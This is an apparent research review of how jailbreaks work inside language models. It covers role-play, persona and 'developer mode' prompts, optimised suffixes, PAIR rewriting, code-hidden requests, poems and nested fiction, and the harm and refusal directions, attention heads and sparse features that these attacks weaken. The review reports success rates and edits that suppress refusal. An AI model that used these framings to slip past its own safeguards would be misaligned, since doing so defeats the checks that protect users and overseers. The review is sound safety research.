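$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^l\!\left(h^l_{\text{request}}\right), \qquad \Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^l\!\left(h^l_{\text{response start}}\right)$$

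When jailbreaks using machine-optimised suffixes succeeded, the refusal score was generally negative, but the harmfulness score stayed high in some cases. Successful persuasion prompts, in which a writer or another model rewords the request to make it sound justified, sometimes turned the harmfulness score negative. In those cases, the model represented the request as harmless before it reached the template tokens.

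Templates, which insert the request into a ready-made text, are the kind of jailbreak closest to role-play. The published example gives the model a persona with a backstory and a manner of speaking, then states the request word for word. Templates behaved more like suffixes than like persuasion, in that they suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness score in some cases remained high. A detector built on this score flagged every successful template prompt in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but only 53.5% in Qwen2.

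Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's message, just before the template markers. By then the model has read all of the framing, so a high score can't arise just because the model hasn't read some of it yet. This is one advantage over the role-play scores of Chowdhury and colleagues, who measured inside a quoted request, before the model had read the rules that followed it.

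However, the study did not place harmless requests in the same templates. A persona that swears and tells lies might raise the harmfulness score whatever the user goes on to ask, so a high score could reflect the persona rather than the request. Chowdhury and colleagues guard against this by using matched harmless requests. Neither study has both the later measuring point and the matched control.

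The "persuasion" category also includes some framing. The published example turns a request about hacking into a hypothetical problem-solving exercise with an educational purpose. Unlike a template, it changes the request itself, and it shifts the emphasis to prevention. A lower harmfulness score therefore doesn't show whether the wording misled the model or the new request really was somewhat less dangerous.

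### Do different attacks leave the same trace?

If jailbreaks all worked by lowering perceived harm, or all by lowering refusal, a tool trained to recognise some successful attacks should also recognise others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and tested the results on five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most methods were not very effective, with median success rates between 2% and 26% depending on the model. The best method against the Ministral model was a role-play persona, which succeeded more than 90% of the time.

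Kirch and colleagues trained probes on the model's state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. When the training data included every attack method, the probes were right at least 70% of the time in every model and more than 80% in three of them. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and trained probes with one left out at a time. On the left-out method, accuracy averaged under 70% in most cases and often fell below chance. Probes transferred better in Ministral, which had no explicit safety training.

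Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but a probe could also produce these results by learning to recognise the attack methods. Success rates varied greatly between methods, so a probe that identified the persona prompt and predicted success would usually be right about Ministral. That rule would not help with a method the probe had never seen. Using equal numbers of successes and failures overall in the training data does not remove this shortcut.

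Some evidence suggests that the probes detected more than which type of attack was used. Edits to the model's internal states guided by non-linear probes nearly doubled the rate of harmful compliance in one direction and reduced it in the other. Linear probes gave weaker control. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may still exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

Ball and colleagues showed that one edit could counter several classes of attack, and Kirch and colleagues showed that one predictor could not recognise them all. The second result limits the claim of a shared mechanism without refuting it, since the same edit may work against attacks with different mechanisms. Neither result settles what happens to perceived harm, because the probes predicted whether attacks would succeed and read the model's state just before the answer, where refusal dominates.

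### Verse and prose

The work on cyberpunk tales suggested that narrative and stylistic cues shift a model's attention. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Qwen3 14B using poems. They used another model to turn 1,197 harmful prose prompts into 1,200 poems. Qwen3 14B gave unsafe answers to the prose prompts 10.4% of the time and to the poems 46.9% of the time.

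One study recorded how strongly the model attended to different parts of the prompt while it wrote the first 50 tokens of its answer. The recordings for each prompt were reduced to 72 numbers, one for each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of token, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation. A linear probe on these numbers told poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Separate probes that predicted whether the answer would be unsafe reached only 67.3% accuracy within prose and 65.8% within poetry, and non-linear classifiers did no better.

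The high accuracy for format is unsurprising, since the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts and attention to punctuation was among the best predictors. It still shows that the jailbreak didn't depend on the model failing to distinguish verse from prose.

The low accuracy for safety is the more interesting result because the probes could use attention during the answer itself. But the researchers kept only the strongest attention from any of the 40 heads in each layer, then averaged over groups of layers. In Llama, three heads in one layer had a large effect on role-play compliance, and these steps could have hidden a comparable signal in Qwen3. The researchers also didn't use a harmfulness direction, so the study can't show whether Qwen3 registered the harm in a poem.

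Experiments on wording suggest an important difference between poems and role-play. In tests on 30 pairs, removing rhyme made the model refuse 5 poems that had worked as jailbreaks, while adding rhyme to prose turned 7 refusals into unsafe answers. Sorokoletova and colleagues examined those 7 cases and found that they had replaced explicit harmful words with milder ones to make the lines rhyme, and that the rhyme itself was not the cause. Restoring the explicit words in poems and removing them from prose changed the model's behaviour in a way that other vocabulary changes did not.

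Writing a harmful request as a poem changes its framing and may also disguise it, because metaphors may replace the alarming words. A role-play that quotes the request keeps those words. A story written in euphemisms would resemble the poem more than the role-play, though readers would call both the story and the role-play fiction.

### Why the studies disagree

Token position explains the largest part of the conflict. According to Zhao and colleagues, Ball and colleagues took their direction from the end of the template, where states differ mainly by whether the model refuses. A successful jailbreak should lower the score there even if the model still represents the harm. The role-play study shows how much position alone can matter, since a reader who saw only its scores at the start of the response might well have concluded that role-play hides the harm.

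Ball and colleagues also tried a direction averaged over all tokens. This avoids relying on a single template token, but it mixes the two positions, so it can't separate perceived harm from refusal either.

Position doesn't explain everything, though. If Ball and colleagues had measured only refusal, the drop should have tracked jailbreak success fairly well. It didn't, so their direction probably mixes several things. Zhao and colleagues found lower harmfulness under persuasion even at the end of the request, where position can't explain it.

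The results also depend on the data used to define the direction. Ball and colleagues compared harmful questions with harmless counterparts. Zhao and colleagues took most of their harmless requests from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so these requests differed from the harmful ones in topic as well as harm. A direction derived from such data may partly measure topic, which should stay the same when a role-play repeats the request. The harm signal would then seem more robust to jailbreaks than it is.

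The harmfulness direction also varies with the type of harm. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues found that the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. They then tried to make the model answer "No" when asked whether requests in this category could cause harm. Subtracting the category's own direction worked every time, while subtracting the average direction across all categories worked in 52% of cases and subtracting the one for political campaigning worked in 32%. A general harmfulness direction can therefore miss some of the harm a model represents, so a set of jailbreaks with an unusual mix of topics could score low even if the model still registers the harm.

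The choice of layer seems to matter less. At the end of the request, internal states grouped by harm across the layers of all three models. At the last template token, they grouped by refusal from the early layers onward in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2, so a reading from one early layer could mislead. Averaging over layers, as Zhao and colleagues did for the jailbreaks, can hide a change that affects only a few layers.

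The remaining factor is the kind of jailbreak, and results differ by kind even within one study. *HARC* (2026), a paper on training models to connect harmfulness with refusal, compares three attacks using the same directions. DAN, a persona prompt, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, made the harmfulness signal negative. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both signals. These figures come from one layer, but the paper reports the same pattern over a range of layers.

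| Kind of prompt | Source | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional role-play with the request quoted | Chowdhury and colleagues | Mostly kept at the request | Mostly lost |
| Jailbreak templates, including personas | Zhao and colleagues | Kept in some cases, less often in Qwen2 | Suppressed |
| Persona prompt (DAN) | *HARC* | Kept | Suppressed |
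| Optimised suffix | Zhao and colleagues | Kept in some cases | Suppressed |
| Persuasive rewriting | Zhao and colleagues | Sometimes reversed | Not described separately |
| Repeated automatic rewriting (PAIR) | *HARC* | Reversed | Active |
| Request hidden in code (CodeAttack) | *HARC* | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The PAIR result is odd because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. Evidently, a score along one refusal direction isn't always enough to produce a refusal.

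The other rows suggest that the model tends to keep registering harm when the attacker leaves the request's wording intact and adds text around it, and that the harm signal is more likely to weaken when the attacker rewrites or hides the request. Role-play that repeats the request is an attack of the first kind, and a hypothetical that rewords it may be one of the second. This pattern is based on a handful of attacks and small models. Nobody has tested it by putting the same request into the same story twice, once word for word and once paraphrased, with a harmless counterpart for each.

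## Which internal components go quiet under a jailbreak and which stay active?

The studies of harm and refusal directions measure the whole residual stream, which is the running total of what the model's components contribute. This total can fall because every component contributes less or because only a few stop contributing. Research on individual attention heads and sparse features can distinguish these cases, and the results mostly suggest that jailbreaks weaken some parts of the model, leave many about as active as before and strengthen others. Most of the experiments pool several kinds of attack, so they are better evidence about jailbreaks in general than about fiction.

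### Tracing a refusal back to attention heads

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) asked which attention heads supply the refusal direction. They computed the direction in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and layer 14 of Llama 2 7B, using the difference-of-means method that Arditi and colleagues introduced, and then worked backwards from it to the heads.

Once the attention weights are fixed, a head does nothing more than multiply the states it reads by a matrix $W$. The part of its output that lies along a direction $r$ can therefore be calculated from its input:

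$$\langle Wx, r \rangle = \langle x, W^{\top} r \rangle$$

Suppose $W$, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), turns the state (1, 2) into (2, 3), and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The output scores 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6 along that direction. Multiplying the direction by the transpose of $W$ gives (2.0, 0.8), and the original state also scores 2.0 + 1.6 = 3.6 along it. So (2.0, 0.8) is the input pattern that this head converts into refusal.

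Yin and colleagues repeated this step layer by layer until every head had its own direction. The calculation ignores normalisation and the multilayer perceptrons. The algorithm as printed also passes the direction back only through the heads, so it leaves out the direct path along the residual stream, which carries an early head's output unchanged to later layers. The resulting scores are therefore rough estimates of each head's contribution.

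They scored each head at the end of the instruction, following Arditi and colleagues, who used the template tokens after the request. They did this for harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreak versions of those requests. The jailbreak methods included machine-optimised suffixes, long prompts filled with example exchanges, the automatic rewriting method PAIR, and AutoDAN, which generates readable attack prompts. Out of roughly 10,000 attack prompts, only 378 for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

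To compare a head's scores on two sets of prompts, the researchers used the overlap of the two distributions:

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\, dx$$

Overlap ranges from 0 for fully separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a head gives low scores to 60% of harmless requests, middle scores to 30% and high scores to 10%, while for harmful requests the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%. Adding the smaller share at each level gives an overlap of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40.

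Yin and colleagues kept the heads whose scores on harmless and harmful requests overlapped by less than 0.5. They then compared each head's scores on the plain harmful requests with its scores on the jailbreaks. If these overlapped by more than 0.5, they counted the head as largely unchanged by the attack. Otherwise, they sorted it by whether its average score had fallen or risen.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
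|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harmful requests, little changed by attacks | 80 | 43 |
| Respond to harmful requests, weaker under attacks | 21 | 20 |
| Respond to harmful requests, stronger under attacks | 17 | 19 |

More than half of the attention heads that responded to harmful requests were about as active during a successful jailbreak as during a refusal. Over 60% of the heads that became less active were in layers 0 to 3, while those that became more active were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

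How many heads count as weakened or strengthened depends heavily on the cut-off. At 0.4, Llama 3 has 7 weakened and 8 strengthened heads, and at 0.6 it has 45 and 51. The general pattern holds at both values, but jailbreaks don't switch off a fixed set of about twenty heads.

### What the weakened heads do

Yin and colleagues imitated the attack by pushing the weakened heads' outputs away from refusal while the models processed plain harmful requests, almost all of which they had previously refused. Llama 3 then answered 99.5% of the requests and Llama 2 answered 83.7%. When the researchers did the same to an equal number of random heads, the models answered only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. A handful of the weakened heads accounted for most of the effect.

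So losing the contribution of a few early attention heads is enough to stop a refusal, even when the request is plainly visible. Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only this way. A more direct test would be to restore the heads' contribution during a jailbreak and check whether the model refuses again.

An attack might weaken these heads simply by surrounding the request with a lot of text. The heads are in layer 0, where the states they read contain information about single tokens without context, so they can respond to an alarming word but not to the meaning of a sentence. Each head's attention weights add up to 1, so a long text around the request draws some attention away from the alarming words. This could lower the head's score even if the model still interprets the request correctly. If so, a long story would have much the same effect as any other long attack.

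The researchers' analysis of individual tokens is partly consistent with this. They divided each head's score into contributions from the original request and from the text the attack added. The request's words contributed about equally to the weakened and strengthened heads. The added text lowered the typical weakened head's score by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the typical strengthened head's score by about the same amount. Some of this difference arises because the researchers had sorted the heads by whether the attack lowered or raised their scores.

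### Harm, refusal or the jailbreak itself

Yin and colleagues call the activity that persists under attack "robust harmful features" and conclude that jailbreaks bypass the model's safety representations instead of erasing them. However, they traced a refusal direction at a position where Zhao and colleagues report that states differ mainly by whether the model accepts or refuses. The persistent activity could therefore be left over from a refusal signal, so it does not by itself show that the model still registers the request as harmful.

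In the token analysis, the heads that strengthened under attack responded mostly to the text around the request, so they may be detecting the style of a jailbreak rather than harm. Testing harmless requests in the same attack text would separate the two explanations, but this comparison used plain harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection.

The amount of activity that persists is also hard to interpret. Averaged over heads in the middle layers, activity during jailbreaks was 56% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced it by a further 18% and 14%. These averages use absolute values, so a head pushing strongly against refusal counts as active, and there is no figure for harmless requests to compare them with. In the role-play study of Chowdhury and colleagues, however, little of the signed contrast remained at the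 start of the response. Both results could be right, since activity can remain high in a model without adding up to a refusal.

### Refusal features and their backups

Attention heads mix many functions, so other researchers have looked at the features of sparse autoencoders. Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for features that cause refusal. They took the features closest to the refusal direction and kept those with the largest effect on the model's next-word probabilities, according to Kumar and Ahuja's *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026). Strengthening or weakening these features could cause or prevent refusals. Swain and Dutta's *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) also reports their finding that these features become less active under jailbreaks.

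Features chosen for their closeness to refusal should weaken when the model doesn't refuse, whether or not it registers harm. The result shows where the refusal signal drops, but features chosen for their response to harmful content might behave differently.

Some of the same researchers then found that refusal can also depend on inactive features. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of features whose removal made the model answer a harmful request. Across 861 plain harmful prompts, they found 2,538 such features for Gemma and 110 for Llama. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect.

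Of these features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama were inactive on the prompts where they mattered, although the researchers had expected them to be active. Removing only the active features worked on 372 prompts in Llama instead of about 600, and on 103 in Gemma instead of about 280. The researchers infer that the inactive features are backups that turn on and sustain the refusal when the model loses the features it normally uses.

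In Llama, 74% of the silent features became active on system tokens after the other features were removed. About 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the whole text. That marker comes before the request, so its state can't contain any information about the request, and features that switch on there cannot be a second detector of harm. It seems more likely that removing the other features disturbed a token that the rest of the prompt relies on. In Gemma, the silent features became active on a range of tokens, which makes a backup detector more plausible there.

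Prakash and colleagues also strengthened the backup features while asking Gemma harmless questions. At low strength, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher strength it called meditation illegal and refused to discuss it. As in the yoga example, this shows that the features can produce a refusal, but not that they detect danger.

Descriptions of the refusal features don't settle the matter either. Automatic labels linked many of these features to punctuation and programming, and only a minority to harm or violence. When three people judged which kinds of harm the Llama features represented, their answers matched the features' activity in only 13.4% of cases.

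### Features that other features hold down

A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt matches it, or because the prompt matches it but other features inhibit it. Attribution graphs leave out both kinds of inactive feature. Fictional framing could work through inhibition, with storytelling features suppressing the ones that normally lead to refusal. Swain and Dutta built a method to look for such inhibition.

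Their score for a feature $f$, called counterfactual activation potential, is a product of three quantities:

$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_{\alpha}(f) \cdot z_{\gamma}(f) \cdot \text{SC}(f)$$

The first, $\alpha$, is how closely the residual stream matches the pattern that activates the feature. The second, $\gamma$, is the total inhibition the feature receives from active features. Both are averages over refused prompts, and $z$ means they are given in standard deviations above or below the mean of all the features compared. SC is the share of refused prompts that the model answers once the feature is removed.

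Swain and Dutta intend the score to be high only if all three quantities are high, but two negative quantities can also produce a high score. A feature with values of −2, −1.5 and 0.5 receives unusually weak input and little inhibition, yet it scores 1.5, the same as a feature with values of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The first quantity also isn't independent of the second, because the residual stream already contains the output of the inhibiting features.

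They applied the method to five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each model, they picked 50 candidate features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones, then removed them one at a time. Between 78% and 100% of the candidates reversed at least one refusal when removed. In the most extreme case, removing a single feature reversed 82.5% of the refusals tested.

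To see what happens under an actual jailbreak, they took refused requests and had PAIR rewrite them until the model complied. The rewrites presented the request as fiction, technical documentation or education, for example. The researchers then compared ten features per model on the original and rewritten prompts:

| Model | Features that weakened | Features that strengthened | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
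| Qwen3 1.7B | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6 | 4 | 60% |

In 19 of the 20 cases where a feature weakened, the inhibition acting on it had risen, sometimes to three or four times its earlier level. This is the best available evidence that a reframed request can lower a refusal-related feature through inhibition. No feature became completely silent, and a third grew stronger. In Gemma 3, the feature whose removal reversed the most refusals was 16% more active under the jailbreak. A feature can therefore be essential to refusing plain requests and still stay active while the model complies.

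Two parts of the procedure could exaggerate the drops. First, the researchers chose refused prompts on which each feature was especially active, so its activity would tend to be lower on any new version of those prompts. Second, they averaged activity over all the tokens in a prompt. Adding a page of story therefore lowers the average for a feature that responds to a few alarming words, even if it responds to those words as strongly as before.

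The researchers also strengthened the inhibiting features directly, without changing the prompt. At the strongest setting, the target features lost 42% of their activity on average, and the model answered 29% of the requests it had refused. Strengthening random features from the same layers by the same factor lowered the target features' activity by 6% and reversed 5% of refusals, so inhibition can cause compliance by itself. But when the researchers reduced the inhibition during a jailbreak, or restored a feature to its earlier level, the model rarely refused again. They conclude that refusal depends on several features together.

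It's less clear what the weakened features represent. In Qwen3 8B, all the candidates were in layers 29 to 35 of 36, and about half were in the last layer, where a feature can do little except influence the next word. The model's highest-scoring features also pushed the state away from the refusal direction. They may have more to do with how Qwen3 words its answers than with whether a request is dangerous.

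### The smallest change that restores a refusal

Restoring several features might work when restoring one isn't enough. For each jailbreak, Kumar and Ahuja look for the smallest set of changes that makes the model refuse again. Their method, LOCA, compares the model's states on a successful jailbreak with its states on the plain request it had refused. It then replaces small parts of the jailbreak's states with values from the plain request.

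Each change affects one sparse-autoencoder direction $v$ at one token $i$. The method estimates the benefit of every possible change by multiplying two numbers:

$$d(i, v) = \Big(\nabla_{h_i} \text{KL}\,(p_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, p_{\text{jailbreak}}) \cdot v\Big)\; \Big((h_{\text{plain}} - h_i) \cdot v\Big)$$

KL measures how much the model's probabilities for its first word differ between the two prompts. To estimate how a change would affect KL, the method multiplies how fast KL changes as the state moves along the direction by how far the state would move. If these values are −0.5 and 1.5, the change should reduce KL by about 0.75. The method makes the most promising change, recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

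Kumar and Ahuja tested it on successful attacks from Kirch and colleagues' collection. In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in the early layers were enough on average. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, Qwen3 8B about ten and Gemma 2 2B about twelve, all in later layers than in Llama. Yeo and colleagues' approach, adapted to the same task, usually failed even with 20 changes. It chooses all its changes at once, whereas Kumar and Ahuja's method recalculates after each one, and an ablation study showed that this accounts for part of their method's advantage. The usefulness of changing one feature evidently depends on which others have already been changed.

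In these tests, "refusal" usually means that the model's first word matched the first word of its original refusal. This measure is imperfect, because in about 10% of the successful Llama jailbreaks, the answers to the plain and jailbroken requests began with the same word. The researchers also judged complete answers for 50 of the Llama jailbreaks after 20 changes, and LOCA still did better than the other methods.

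The positions of the changes fit the division between request and response. In Llama's early layers, the method mostly changed tokens in the user's message, and in the middle layers it shifted towards the template tokens and punctuation. The information that determines refusal seems to move from the words of the request to the template tokens before the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues found the contrast missing at those tokens in role-play.

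In one published example, a persona prompt generated by AutoDAN told Llama to act in a privileged "developer mode" and asked about acquiring firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal. The first strengthened a feature at the template token for the assistant's turn, where it is normally active after harmful requests. The second, made at a punctuation mark in the prompt, weakened a feature that is normally active after requests for computer code.

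Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the persona suppressed a feature associated with harmful requests and made the prompt resemble a harmless programming task. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly treated the acrostic partly as a recipe. But the harm-related feature's weakness just before the answer doesn't show whether the model had registered the harm when it read the request. When Kumar and Ahuja repeated the analysis in layer 3, they needed five changes to restore the refusal, and the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. They think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

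A control experiment suggests that the explanations are less specific than they first appear. The jailbreak and the plain request differ in length, so the researchers had to choose which token of the plain request would supply each new value. Choosing at random worked as well as the more careful schemes they tried. They suspect that nearly every token of a refused request carries a similar safety signal. If so, the changes may work more by adding a general push towards refusal than by undoing the effect of the particular framing.

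### Attribution graphs of open models

An attribution graph could in principle show which path a framing interrupts. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared Llama 2 7B's graphs for pairs of prompts, one harmless and the other an attack, such as an instruction to ignore earlier rules, a role-play, a "developer mode" or a sudden change of subject. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded.

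For each pair, the researchers took the 20 strongest paths in the graph of the harmless prompt and measured how much their strength changed in the graph of the attack. They call this change rerouting. Rerouting was greater in successful attacks (correlation 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). Success was not significantly related to the number of features that weakened, the number that newly appeared or the overall difference between the graphs. Wagle and colleagues therefore suggest that jailbreaks steer computation around the safety features and leave them active.

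The comparison cannot support that conclusion because the harmless prompts were not plain versions of the harmful requests. In one pair, the harmless prompt asked about photosynthesis, and the attack told the model to comply with everything. Paths will change between two such prompts whether or not a safety mechanism is involved. The measure of "safety suppression" also counted every feature that weakened, whatever it represented, and it was zero in 23 of the 30 pairs. Finding out whether any safety feature had stayed active would require a comparison with the refused harmful request.

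The graphs are also much coarser than those of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The transcoders have 4,096 features per layer, no more than the number of values in each of the model's state vectors, which limits how well they can separate concepts. Without error nodes, the replacement model's outputs bore almost no relation to the real model's, so most of the graphs' accuracy comes from these nodes, which nobody can interpret.

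In a final test, Wagle and colleagues removed the three features that had grown most in each successful attack. The model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. They state in their abstract that targeted interventions improved robustness, but this experiment showed no improvement. The failure is consistent with the other evidence that a jailbreak's effect is spread over many features.

Zenity Labs, a security company, has published a graph for a prompt that is closer to a hypothetical. In the *Appendix* to its post *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs*, the prompt is a conversation in which the user asks for a script to attack a website, the assistant declines, and the user then asks it to assume a licensed setting. The refusal was part of the prompt, so the model did not write it during the test. Zenity Labs presents the result as partial compliance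 and uses it to illustrate a long causal chain from the input through an intermediate feature to the output. To separate the effect of the supposed licence from the effect of asking a second time, Zenity Labs would need to test the same conversation without the supposition.

### How much of this concerns framings

Several of these studies include role-play or fiction among their prompts, but few give results for it alone.

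| Work | Prompts | Result for a framing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Successful attacks of several kinds | Attacks pooled in the analysis of heads |
| Prakash and colleagues | Plain harmful requests | None; they leave role-play to future work |
| Swain and Dutta | PAIR rewrites, including fiction and educational pretexts | Rewrites pooled in the main results |
| Kumar and Ahuja | Attacks from a collection of 35 methods | One "developer mode" example |
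| Wagle and colleagues | 30 attacks, including role-play | Two successful examples, both changes of subject |
| Zenity Labs | One conversation with a supposed licensed setting | The example itself |

Swain and Dutta's results are the closest evidence on fictional framing, but PAIR can change the request as well as its surroundings, and in *HARC* it reversed the harmfulness signal. The features that weakened in Swain and Dutta's experiment may therefore have responded to milder wording rather than to the story around it. Analyzing their fictional rewrites separately, and checking which of them kept the original words, would help decide between these explanations.

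The studies of role-play and of other attacks examined attention heads in different parts of the network. The three heads that carried the scenario's effect in the role-play study were in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, while Yin and colleagues examined heads only up to layer 12 in Llama 3 8B. The later heads might pass on a loss that began in the early layers, or role-play might affect only the later heads. Scoring the early heads on the role-play prompts and their harmless counterparts would distinguish these two possibilities.

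## When do other models recognise harm only after they have started answering?

A harm signal that is weak before a model answers can strengthen once the model has written something dangerous itself. The clearest example is Llama 3.1 8B, whose harm signal for automatically rewritten requests was negative at the end of the prompt but strong during the answer. With a persona prompt, which is closer to role-play, the signal was strong from the start, so late recognition can't explain why that prompt worked.

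### Late recognition, late refusal and stated risk

A model that objects halfway through an answer may have registered the harm only then, as Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly did with the acrostic. Or it may have registered the harm when it read the request but been slow to refuse. The text of the answer alone doesn't show which happened, because both look like a change of mind. A model that writes out its reasoning may also state the danger there and comply anyway.

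Researchers can compare the harm score at the end of the request with the score during the answer to tell whether a model registered harm before it started answering or only afterwards. When a model states the risk and still complies, they also need the harm and refusal scores at the tokens where it states the risk.

A harm score taken midway through a harmful answer might reflect only the dangerous words the model has already written. Comparing it with scores for harmless answers on the same subject and in the same framing would help rule this out.

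"Late" can also refer to layers instead of tokens. A signal that appears only in the last layers as the model processes the end of the prompt is still present before the answer begins.

### Harm and refusal directions for the answer

A direction computed at the end of a request may not suit the tokens of an answer. *HARC* therefore computes separate directions from answers, using three kinds of text: harmless answers, harmful answers and refusals. Because the models normally refused the harmful requests, the researchers suppressed refusal to obtain harmful answers. They averaged the model's states over the first 32 tokens of each text and subtracted:

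$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

They then measured the harm signal while Llama 3.1 8B answered DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack prompts. The signal was strong for DAN, where it had been present from the start, and for PAIR, where it had been negative before the answer. It was only moderate for CodeAttack, which had suppressed it before the answer.

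The PAIR results therefore fit late recognition, as do the CodeAttack results, though less strongly. The DAN results fit a model that registers harm throughout but doesn't refuse. PAIR prompts, unlike the acrostic, need no decoding, so a model can miss the harm in ordinary readable prose and register it only when it writes the answer. *HARC* attributes the negative score to rewrites that resemble educational or safety-minded questions.

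The refusal signal also rose during the answers to DAN and PAIR. The paper concludes that it rose too late to change them, but it may also have been too weak. Suppose the average states are (0, 0) for harmless answers, (4, 1) for harmful ones and (5, 5) for refusals. The refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful answers, which is (1, 4) before scaling to unit length. Harmless answers then score 0, harmful answers score 4 + 4 = 8, and refusals score 5 + 20 = 25. A harmful answer can therefore have a clearly raised refusal signal that is still far below the level of a refusal.

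Kwon's experiment with supplied openings is some independent evidence that timing matters, since adding the harm direction early in the answer restored far more refusals than adding it later. But nobody ran this test with the PAIR or DAN jailbreaks.

*HARC* also gives little evidence about when the signal rises. Its main comparison measures the signal for each kind of prompt at the answer token where it peaks, because that position varies between attacks. Choosing the peak makes a rise look larger than it would at a fixed token. Harmless answers still scored low, so this choice probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

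The evidence for Qwen2.5 7B is less clear because the paper reports moderate to high harm scores for PAIR prompts before the answer in one passage and negative scores in another. If the first passage is right, Qwen did not recognise the harm late. The harm directions for the request and the answer were also only loosely related, with a cosine of 0.31 in layer 27, so scores along the two are hard to compare.

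The researchers computed the same directions in Mistral, Phi and Gemma models. In all five model families, the directions for harm and refusal in the answer were distinct, and each partly aligned with the corresponding direction for the request. This is stronger evidence for the method than for late recognition, because the published comparison of attacks covers only Llama and Qwen.

### Following the signal token by token

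In *JailbreakScope* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues tracked models through whole answers instead of averaging over the first 32 tokens. They tested seven jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and two fine-tuned versions of Llama, Vicuna 7B and 13B. One method, DeepInception, sets the request inside nested layers of fiction.

Researchers trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using the model's state at the last token of each prompt. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy approached 99% from about the tenth layer. They then identified the words most strongly associated with each probe's direction. For two of the three types of probe, these were words such as "Sure" at the harmless end and "cannot" or "Sorry" at the harmful end.

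The probe is better understood as a measure of how close the model is to refusing, although He and colleagues treat its output as the model's perception of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that states at the end of the prompt differ mainly by whether the model will refuse, and the favoured words suggest the same.

The second measurement looks at individual attention heads. For each head, the researchers calculated how much its output favours a refusing word over an agreeing one:

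$$\text{refusal score} = F(x)\,W_U[w_-] - F(x)\,W_U[w_+]$$

Here $F(x)$ is the head's output, and $W_U$ converts it into scores for the refusing word $w_-$ and the agreeing word $w_+$. A head that raises "Sorry" by 3 and "Sure" by 1 has a refusal score of 2. In Llama 2 7B, a head in layer 21 contributed most to refusals, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement.

The researchers scaled the refusal head's activity so that 1 is its average on plain harmful prompts, and the agreement head's activity so that 1 is its average on harmless prompts. The table gives the results for two models, rounded to two decimal places.

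| Prompt | Llama 2 7B, agreement | Llama 2 7B, refusal | Llama 3 8B, agreement | Llama 3 8B, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
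| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

The paper summarises these results as showing that jailbreaks generally suppress refusal and strengthen agreement. In Llama 2 7B, however, PAIR and GCG's optimised suffixes mainly raised the agreement head and left the refusal head at its full level. AutoDAN lowered the refusal head by about a quarter and left the agreement head near zero.

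DeepInception had the most consistent effect on these two models, but the refusal head kept 70% to 76% of its activity in the other three. The head is also an imperfect measure in Llama 3, where harmless prompts activate it at 0.56. Nested fiction reduced its activation below that level.

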